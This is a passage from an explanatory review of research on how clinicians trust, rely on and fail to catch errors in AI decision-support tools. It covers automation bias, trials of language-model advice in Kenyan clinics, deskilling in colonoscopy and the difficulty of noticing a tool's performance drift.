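The best test with clinicians is *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), in which 50 licensed American pharmacists checked whether a photograph of a filled bottle matched the prescription. Each pharmacist did 100 checks with each of two kinds of AI help and 100 without any. After every AI-assisted check, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. The AI was normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy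 to about 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

Trust ratings changed by an average of 15.8 points after an error and 3.0 points after a correct output. Kim and colleagues call this negativity bias, meaning that people lose trust faster than they build it.

An unbiased observer would show much of the same asymmetry. Someone who has seen a tool give eight right answers and two wrong ones might estimate its accuracy at 80%. Another right answer would raise the estimate to 82%, while another wrong one would lower it to 73%. The error moves the estimate four times as far because errors are rarer. If a tool has been right in a share *p* of cases, an error should move the estimate *p*/(1 − *p*) times as far as a success. At 79% accuracy that ratio is 3.8, and the pharmacists' ratio was 5.3. The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, but it suggests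 that most of the asymmetry was reasonable inference and the rest was extra weight on errors.

The evidence of overreaction is better where people already had a fair idea of a tool's error rate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, mentions studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the tool's performance had stayed within expected bounds. A hospital that took such a collapse as a sign of degradation would investigate a tool that was working as expected.

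The circumstances of an error also affect how far trust falls. In one of Kim and colleagues' set-ups, pharmacists saw the AI's verdict from the start. In the other, they saw a message only if their decision differed from the AI's. When the AI wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell by 18 points if the pharmacist had decided correctly and then saw a message, and by 16 points if the verdict had been visible throughout. It fell by only 11 points when the pharmacist had made the same mistake and so saw no message, although that figure is based on 22 cases. Wrongly rejecting a bottle mainly causes extra work, while accepting a wrong pill is more dangerous for the patient. For wrongly accepted pills, the researchers found no significant difference between the set-ups. In practice, nobody announces the right answer, so an error that the clinician shares would probably not reduce trust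 in the tool at the time.

Repeated exposure to errors does not always reduce trust. Choudhury and colleagues divided 68 clinicians between two series of cases, each with ten correct and eleven deliberately wrong recommendations. The first four recommendations in both series were correct. When the fifth was wrong, average trust fell to about 3.5 on a seven-point scale in both groups, from 5.4 in one of them. The clinicians gave these ratings before learning whether the advice was right, so they were reacting to the advice itself. Over all 21 cases, trust declined in one series and held steady in the other. The series used different patients and only one had a time limit, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Clinicians also accepted much of the wrong advice to which they had given lower trust ratings, so their reliance on the tool did not always match their trust in it.

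### Experience without feedback

The nurses, physicians and pharmacists in these experiments were told the right answer straight away, which rarely happens in clinical practice. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public, not clinicians, 15 AI assessments of skin lesions but never told them which were correct. Each assessment came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced the result. Participants' trust did not match the AI's performance any better as they saw more cases. Only an introduction disclosing the model's weaknesses reliably affected the match, and it did so in their judgements of individual cases.

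Fifteen cases is a short trial, and lay people know less about skin than dermatologists do. But the conditions resemble a hospital's in an important way, because feedback on whether the tool was right can be slow or absent there too. Sepsis can take days to confirm, so a nurse may handle many more alerts before learning whether the first was right.

Even with perfect feedback, experience can make people slower to notice a change. The pharmacists' trust moved less as the session went on. Each error changed it by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so the last of the 21 errors in a set of 100 changed it by about eight points less than the first. This is appropriate for a tool that never changes, because a long record should outweigh one more result, but it becomes a weakness when performance declines. Suppose a pharmacist has seen 200 outputs, of which 160 were right. Accuracy then drops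 from 80% to 60%, and 30 of the next 50 outputs are right. A pharmacist who gave every case equal weight would still put accuracy at 76% (190 of 250). Giving recent cases more weight would lower the estimate sooner, but it would also cause more false suspicions after ordinary runs of bad luck.

Showing clinicians how uncertain an AI is can make their trust depend more on the current output and less on the tool's reputation. In an earlier pharmacy experiment, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025), some pharmacists saw a plot of how uncertain the AI was about each pill. Their trust changed more from one pill to the next and depended less on their previous ratings than that of pharmacists without the plot. Such a plot would not reveal every decline in a tool's performance, though, because a model can be confidently wrong about patients or images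 unlike those it was trained on.

Trust that has fallen may also fail to recover after the tool is fixed. Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments in which people's trust sometimes kept declining while an automated system became more reliable, and was hard to rebuild after a period of poor performance. Because the order of events matters as well as the number of errors, clinicians may trust a tool less than its record deserves if it started badly and improved, or more than it deserves if it started well and declined.

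### SHAKED: falling use of an accurate tool

A fall in how often clinicians open a tool could mislead a hospital that tracks use because trust is hard to measure. Researchers tested SHAKED, a decision support tool built on several language models, in an emergency department for four weeks in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, a summary of the study, expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study period.

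Use also fell within each shift. Each hour on duty multiplied the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, a doctor with a 60% chance of using the tool at one point (odds of 1.5) would have about a 29% chance four hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to exhaustion. That may well explain the fall within shifts, although hours on duty are only a proxy for tiredness. It explains the fall over four weeks less easily. Doctors start each shift fresh, so average use should stay level unless shifts become longer or harder. The novelty may have worn off, and doctors may also have found that the tool saved them little time. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and the 9.4-minute reduction in consultation time could have been due to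 chance.

Alternatively, the doctors may have learned when the tool was worth using. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. If they did learn this, some of the decline in use was calibration, because doctors stopped opening the tool when they already knew what to do for a patient.

Whatever the cause, use more than halved while reviewers found almost nothing wrong with the outputs. A hospital that saw the same decline after a faulty update could not tell from usage alone that the tool was at fault. Low use also gives doctors fewer chances to catch an error. With the same number of patients, doctors who consult a tool 30% of the time see less than half as many outputs as those who consult it 68% of the time.

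### What surveys of trust can show

Surveys avoid that confusion by asking clinicians directly, but they usually ask about AI in general. Choudhury and colleagues asked 68 participants such questions before their experiment, having recruited them in August and September 2025. Average trust in AI was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint, and 32 of the 68 had used AI in medical practice in the previous six months. The participants came from a paid online panel and nobody checked their licences, so these figures are weak evidence about the professions as a whole.

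General trust in AI had no clear association with trust in individual recommendations once the researchers adjusted for how much people wanted to use AI. A clinician may think well of AI but doubt a particular recommendation, or the reverse. A hospital's average trust score could easily stay level while one of its tools failed.

People who score high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation are not necessarily careless users. Lee and See cite a laboratory study in which people monitored an automated system of constant reliability. High scorers detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they say the idea needs more research.

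### How clinicians learn a tool's limits

Some clinicians experiment with a tool to make up for the lack of feedback. The Dutch clinicians told Mingels and colleagues that, without formal training, they learned how a tool behaved by changing the inputs and watching the output. They did this with invented patients before using a tool in practice, and sometimes with real patients. One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vigorous patient would respond to the treatment.

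Changing a tool's inputs teaches a clinician which ones matter and how sharply the output changes, but not whether the output is right. Entering a fit 80-year-old's age as 70 may even make the prediction worse, because the patient differs from a typical 70-year-old in ways the model may not take into account. Experimenting could still expose some malfunctions. A clinician who knew that a higher lactate level normally raised a sepsis score would have reason for suspicion if it suddenly made no difference. But few people keep testing a tool once they feel they know it.

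In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), the same team asked clinicians what they wanted to be told. They mainly wanted a way to judge whether their patient resembled the patients the model was trained on. Developers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), a single number for how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians found it hard to use. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance between sensitivity and specificity for the question at hand. An AI expert thought most doctors assumed the figure applied equally to every patient. The clinicians all worked at specialised or academic centres and had agreed to talk about AI, so they probably knew more about it than most of their colleagues.

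A controlled study supports their request. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave 272 participants information about an AI's performance in five different ways. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but describing its performance on earlier, similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The paper draws lessons for physicians, but its abstract identifies the people studied only as "participants", so the result is not evidence about doctors specifically.

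The likely reason is that a note saying the tool was right in 11 of the last 20 similar patients gives a user grounds for treating one output differently from another, which an overall accuracy of 85% does not. Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better, and the researchers conclude that people calibrate their trust more through exposure than through explanation. In a hospital, such a note would need to draw on recent cases with confirmed outcomes. Cases from before a decline in the tool's performance would give clinicians a precise but misleading reason to trust it.

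### When an update makes experience misleading

Clinicians who have learned where a tool fails can perform worse with it after an update, even if the update makes the tool more accurate. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem. People learn when to accept an AI's output and when to check it. If an update corrects many old errors but introduces a few new ones where users have stopped checking, the person and the AI together may do worse than before.

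Suppose a tool is wrong only about patients with kidney disease, and a doctor has learned to check its output for all of those patients and accept it for the rest. The table shows what might happen over 100 patients, assuming the doctor's checks catch every error.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 80 | 85 |
| Errors in kidney patients, which the doctor checks | 20 | 5 |
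| Errors in other patients, which the doctor accepts | 0 | 10 |

The new version makes fewer errors, but the doctor now misses ten of them, up from none. Bansal and colleagues assessed this risk by measuring compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 70 out of 80, or 88%. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three prediction tasks, including predicting death in hospital, but penalising new errors during training could help. Their experiments on teamwork used online workers, so the size of the effect among clinicians is uncertain.

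Many hospital tools produce a risk score rather than a yes or no. In 2023, Ötleş, Denton and Wiens adapted the compatibility measure to these scores in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*. Their version takes pairs of patients that the old model ranked correctly and measures how often the new model keeps them in the same order. Using hospital records, they showed that developers could make an updated model more compatible with the old one without making it less accurate.

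Reports of an improved tool seldom include the number of cases that the old version detected but the new one misses, which users need to know. The newer version of the mammography tool gave a high score to 47 more screen-detected cancers than the older one. That net gain is equally consistent with gaining 47 cancers and losing none, or gaining 67 and losing 20. In the second case, a radiologist who had learned to rely on the old version would risk missing those 20 cancers.

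Drift can have the same effect without a new software version. When technicians upgraded the Scottish X-ray units, the AI's behaviour changed although its code did not. A radiologist who had spent two years learning how the tool behaved would have been confident in detailed knowledge that was now out of date.

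## When clinicians accept wrong outputs

Clinicians whose knowledge of a tool is out of date can still catch its errors if they check each output against the patient or the image. Automation bias weakens that check. It leads to errors of commission, such as treating a patient for pneumonia because an AI mistook heart failure for pneumonia, and errors of omission, such as missing a finding the tool did not flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

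A failing tool invites both errors. Excess alerts lead to commission when clinicians believe them, and missing alerts lead to omission.

### Why people watch a steady tool less closely

The classic evidence on omission comes from a flight simulator study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's detection rate was constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

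After about 20 minutes, people using the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine kept changing. But people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and the routine's reliability then made no difference.

That last result suggests that people were rationing their attention rather than being lazy. Someone with three tasks will neglect the one that seems to need no attention, and clinicians nearly always have other tasks. The participants were not clinicians, and the sessions lasted only half an hour. But if the same thing happens over months, users of a tool that worked steadily for two years would be out of the habit of checking it by the time it declined.

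### False findings on scans

Most experiments on commission errors have used medical images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a grade they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggested grades were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly.

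| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap probably overstates the harm because every reading came with a suggestion, so the comparison mixes the benefit of correct suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than real systems are, and that no patient depended on the answers.

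A later study of a commercial product found a smaller effect, mostly among beginners. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained a false mark.

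Inexperienced readers read the falsely marked spots 30 times without the marks and were certain 19 times that there was no aneurysm. With the marks, they were certain only 7 times, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The change was smaller and not statistically significant among moderately experienced readers. Very experienced readers were certain 19 times out of 30 with or without the marks. Each group had only three readers, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

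The two tools also gave different kinds of output. An aneurysm mark points to one spot on one vessel, where a neuroradiologist can look and recognize a harmless loop. A BI-RADS grade sums up a whole examination, so checking it means repeating much of the reading. Sánchez suggests that clinicians benefit from AI when they can check its output with little effort, although nobody has tested this directly.

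The same software helped readers find real aneurysms. Sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% across all nine radiologists, while specificity stayed at 79%. Inexperienced readers found all of the aneurysms with the software, up from 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. The tool was mostly not harmful on these scans, but a hospital that looked only at the false marks would conclude that it was.

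Two radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a positive AI finding even if they doubted it.

Explanations do not seem to do much to stop clinicians from accepting wrong AI outputs. The University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a test that the university's researchers published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

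Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if they also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce that loss. Some maps plainly highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an older patient. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to understand what it shows and then conclude that the model is unreliable.

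By a rough calculation from these figures, clinicians would do worse with the tool than without it once more than about one output in five was biased (2.9 / 14.2). This assumes that an ordinary output raises accuracy by 2.9 points and a biased one lowers it by 11.3.

Clinicians may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. But a faulty model can give the same wrong advice throughout a hospital, reaching far more people than a colleague who advises a few a day.

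### What the tool leaves unmarked

The Munich radiologists worried little about aneurysms that the software might miss, because many assumed its makers had tuned it for high sensitivity. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes suggests that this confidence could lead clinicians to miss disease. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI.

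The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in a screening clinic could be quite different. AI can still help overall. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported screening had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and the same specificity. The extra cancers readers found because the AI marked them outnumbered any they missed because the AI left them unmarked.

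That balance depends on how good the AI is. Suppose readers find 71% of cancers without AI. With it, they find 95% of the cancers it marks and 39% of those it misses. The 95% is invented, and the other two figures come from the eye-tracking study.

| Cancers the AI marks, out of 100 | Cancers found with the AI | Cancers found without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89 | 71 |
| 70 | 78 | 71 |
| 50 | 67 | 71 |

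The tool does more harm than good when its sensitivity falls below about 57%. In practice the threshold would probably be higher, because the cancers an AI misses are likely to be harder to detect than average, and readers working alone would find more than 71% of the cancers it catches. However, readers might become more careful if the AI's misses became obvious, though a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more.

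### Catching an error and noticing a decline

These experiments measure whether clinicians catch individual errors, not whether they notice that a tool has become worse, which requires comparing its recent errors with earlier ones. The mammography experiment accidentally came close to testing this, because the supposed AI was right all of the first ten times but only 28 of the next 40. However, the reported accuracy figures are averages, so they do not show whether the radiologists had grown warier by the end.

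A clinician can be good at catching a tool's individual errors but bad at recognizing and reporting that the tool is failing, or the reverse. A radiologist who corrects every false mark may treat each as a one-off and never mention it. Another who accepts most of the false marks may see a run of normal biopsy results months later and report a problem with the tool.

Even so, automation bias makes a decline in a tool's accuracy harder to see. Suppose its errors rise from 5 to 10 in every 100 outputs. A clinician who catches every error notices five more, but one who catches 40% notices only two more, four instead of two. If the second clinician also becomes less attentive and catches 20%, they still notice two, and the tool seems to be working as well as before.

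### Fluent advice from language models

Language models can justify a wrong answer in confident, readable prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of whether physicians who know about this danger can resist it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictional cases. They could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half.

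The course did not stop the physicians from accepting wrong outputs, but it may have helped. Sánchez points out that the trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

Other studies found physicians more resistant. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when the AI was wrong and rose by about 13% when it was right. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a medical model called AMIE and caught most of its hallucinations (made-up details). The cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses,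 but this figure excludes any they failed to recognise.

Differences in the kind of error may explain much of the disagreement. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild, and one example was an assumption about the patient's sex, which anyone with the record open can check. Researchers who plant errors choose ones that matter clinically and could plausibly mislead. A tool that degraded in real use might produce either kind, so neither set of results can show how many of its errors physicians would catch.

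Physicians also ignore good advice from AI. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. They would have scored higher if they had deferred to the model more. Telling physicians to be more sceptical of AI might therefore lead them to reject some wrong answers but more right ones. They need the calibrated trust described earlier, which is hard to achieve when checking an answer takes as much work as reaching one.

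### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from the 16 Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, which belong to Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In 2024, clinicians could press a button in the record system to get advice from GPT-4o on the patient in front of them. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations.

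The reviewers found 115 recommendations actively harmful, and rated 37 of them as major concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians carried 67 of these into the final notes, 25 fully and 42 partly. Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes as a result.

According to the paper's abstract, the model fully removed an existing risk in 118 consultations, but in the detailed results it fully mitigated the risk in 67 of these and partly mitigated it in the other 51.

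Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This gap may arise because the clinicians had already written down a plan when they consulted the model. They had to change that plan to benefit from good advice, whereas harmful advice often required no change. When the researchers audited the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistaken test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician who kept to the original plan could therefore count as following harmful advice in one consultation and ignoring beneficial advice in another, without preferring bad advice.

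Much of what looks like automation bias here may therefore be inertia. In 362 consultations, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. The model's endorsement of a mistaken plan still matters, because it gives a clinician who might have reconsidered a reason not to.

The same network then ran a randomised trial of a newer version, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). This version checked the record automatically as the clinical officer filled it in, and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. It recorded a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms,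 needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure in the trial were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

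That result is compatible with the earlier study, in which harmful advice reached the notes in 4.6% of consultations, or about 46 per 1,000. Most harmful recommendations were minor, and many coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. If one in 50 of the adopted harmful recommendations had led to treatment failure, that would have meant about one extra failure per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so it could not rule out an increase of that size.

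The trial also measured a net effect, so help for some patients could hide harm to others. Its designers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that it could not reliably detect rare harms. The newer version may also have been safer, because its instructions steered the model towards Kenyan treatment guidelines.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 outputs from the trial that came with a red alert, the tool's most serious warning. They judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and 918 safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of those (716 minus 195) must have involved advice that the clinician had not fully followed. After red alerts, then, clinicians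 more often failed to make full use of sound advice than accepted bad advice.

Clinicians did notice some of the model's faults. In a parallel study, Penda's staff said they lost confidence when the tool gave advice that did not fit their clinics, such as suggesting an unavailable drug. Clinicians notice that kind of error immediately but may never learn of a missed diagnosis, so the errors that lower their trust are not necessarily the ones that endanger patients.

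### Drafted notes and replies

A model's advice reaches the record only if the clinician acts on it, but when a model drafts the note or the reply to a patient, its errors reach the record or the patient unless the clinician removes them.

The Kenyan reviewers found errors that could also appear in a draft. The model expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician had recorded nothing about hydration. Most readers would catch the wrong expansion, but the statement about dehydration reads like a routine finding, and to catch it, a clinician has to remember whether they examined the patient for dehydration. Omissions are even harder to catch because the text contains no incorrect statement to notice.

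In a Japanese pilot trial cited in the Kenyan trial's report, notes that a language model drafted and a provider reviewed were better than notes providers wrote alone, and no less accurate. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated notes as more comprehensive when clinicians had the tool. But language models are good at producing text that looks complete, so a better note is weak evidence that someone checked it carefully.

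*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial, which checked whether physicians copied text from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that the physicians had not adopted the chatbot's text directly. But an occasional copied error would not have made the notes systematically different, so this test would probably have missed it.

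The flight-simulator experiments suggest that clinicians will check drafts less closely if the drafts stay consistently good and other work competes for their attention. The Kenyan studies do not show whether this happens. The safety review covered three months, during which use of the tool rose at nearly every clinic. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the review may miss longer-term changes. The trial rated finished notes, not how carefully clinicians had reviewed the suggestions.

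A hospital could count how many drafts its clinicians edit, but a decline would be hard to interpret. Suppose a doctor changes 40 of every 100 drafts in January and 20 in June. The drafts may have improved, or the doctor may have stopped correcting matters of style or stopped reading closely. Suppose also that ten drafts in each month contain a serious error. The doctor might correct nine of them in both months, or nine in January and only four in June, which would be less safe. Editing could fall by the same amount in either case. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare a sample of signed text with what happened in the consultation.

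### Whether the skill to catch errors fades

Clinicians catch wrong outputs by using their own skill, which may weaken if an AI does part of the work every day. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one study that had measured this directly. In it, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres had performed without AI. They compared the three months before the centres introduced polyp-detection software with the three months after. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later period was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors.

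Sánchez regards this as an early signal, not proof. The study was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison, so the season, a change in patient mix or another trend could explain the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts, and the result may not apply to other specialties. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also say the long-term effects of AI on clinicians' skills are poorly quantified.

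Even if the software caused the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skills but searched less actively because they were used to seeing a box appear around a polyp. A few weeks of unassisted work might restore their old habits, whereas endoscopists who had become worse at recognising flat polyps might need retraining. Either problem could lower detection rates, so the rates don't show which one occurred.

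A centre whose software always worked would probably still detect more adenomas than it did before adopting the software. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, similar software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a larger change than the drop in Poland. The endoscopists' own skill matters most when the software is unavailable or has started to miss polyps.

The Polish endoscopists could hardly have noticed the change in their own performance. On average, each found adenomas in about 12 of 42 unassisted procedures before the software arrived and 8 of 34 afterwards, a difference they might have put down to luck. A similar decline in the software would have been as hard for them to notice. If an endoscopist and the software both began to miss the same flat polyps, their findings would still match, and the endoscopist would have no reason to suspect that either had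 got worse.

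## Why individual clinicians rarely see enough to detect a decline

The endoscopists' difficulty was mostly that each saw too few cases, and nearly every clinician who works with an AI tool has the same problem. Results from a small number of cases vary by chance, so to tell a real change from luck, a clinician needs to see enough cases and know how each one turned out.

### A large fall in sensitivity, seen by one clinician

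Suppose the sensitivity of the sepsis tool in the invented hospital falls from 80% to 60% while its specificity stays at 85%, perhaps because a laboratory result now reaches it too late. The tool then flags 60 of the 100 septic patients instead of 80, and still flags 285 patients without sepsis. If 20 clinicians divide the 2,000 patients equally, each has 100 patients, five of them septic. The table shows the change for the whole hospital and for an average clinician.

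| | Hospital before | Hospital after | One clinician before | One clinician after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 365 | 345 | 18 | 17 |
| True alerts | 80 | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| False alerts | 285 | 285 | 14 | 14 |
| PPV | 22% | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| Septic patients missed | 20 | 40 | 1 | 2 |

The hospital now misses twice as many septic patients, but each clinician gets only one fewer alert, and the number of false alerts has not changed.

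Chance variation can easily hide a difference of one true alert. If true alerts occur at random and a clinician gets an average of four per 100 patients when the tool is working normally, the clinician will still get three or fewer about 43% of the time. After the average falls to three, that happens about 65% of the time. A clinician who kept a careful count and found only three would therefore have little reason to suspect the tool.

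Another false alert is even weaker evidence of a decline. False alerts make up 78% of all alerts before the decline and 83% after it, so the next alert is only 1.06 times as likely to be false if the tool has declined. A clinician would have to see about 12 false alerts in a row to double the odds that something had changed. The tool misses 20% of septic patients before the decline and 40% after it, so one missed patient doubles the odds, but clinicians seldom find out about missed patients.

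### Outcomes that clinicians never learn

The table assumes that clinicians eventually learn which of their patients had sepsis, but often they don't. Many hospital doctors work in one place for a block of shifts and then pass their patients to someone else. *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians* points out that doctors may not learn the outcomes of their earlier decisions unless they follow up. Finding out is particularly hard in emergency departments, according to *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, and many sepsis alerts appear there.

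Clinicians seem to be interested in what happens to their patients, even if they rarely find out. In a survey of German ambulance services, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 47% of respondents said they often or very often wondered what the final diagnosis had been after taking a patient to hospital, and 95% said they would use an official way to find out. Respondents probably care more about feedback than their colleagues do, but it seems that many would follow up if it were easy.

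Some outcomes take longer to learn than others. Kopanitsa's ward deterioration tool predicted transfer to intensive care, which staff could usually confirm within 1 to 3 days. Outcomes for a model based on scans took 7 to 30 days. A doctor who learns the outcomes of only half the flagged patients needs twice as long to collect the same evidence.

The outcomes that clinicians do hear about may also be a biased sample. A colleague is more likely to mention a patient who nearly died of unrecognised sepsis than one whose blood cultures came back clear. A doctor who hears about two near-deaths in a month may suspect a tool that is no worse than before. And prompt treatment can prevent the outcome a tool predicted, which makes a correct alert look false.

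Patients whom the tool never flagged are the hardest to learn about. The invented hospital has 1,635 of them before the decline and 1,655 after it. A clinician who followed up every one would find sepsis in one in 82 before the decline and one in 41 after it, but nobody has time to do that. Starting with the septic patients and checking which of them the tool had flagged would be more efficient. But the intensive-care doctor who treats a septic patient may not know whether an alert appeared in the emergency department two days earlier, and the emergency nurse who saw no alert may not know that the patient became septic.

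### The Veterans Health Administration's risk score

One of the largest studies of drift shows that a real decline may change little of what clinicians see. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration calculates every week for veterans in primary care. The score estimates a veteran's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days and ranks it against everyone else's from 0 to 99. It comes from logistic regression, an older statistical method than the neural networks behind many newer tools, but it also learns from past records and can drift for the same reasons.

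Developers trained this version on records from 2016, and the health system began using it in January 2019. Kolla and colleagues applied the original formula to each year's records from 2016 to 2020, using December scores, and checked what had happened to patients by the following March. Their data included 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million veterans. They counted a veteran as flagged if the score was 90 or above, a threshold that several of the health system's programmes use.

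| Scores from December | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans flagged | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Veterans hospitalised or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| PPV | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |

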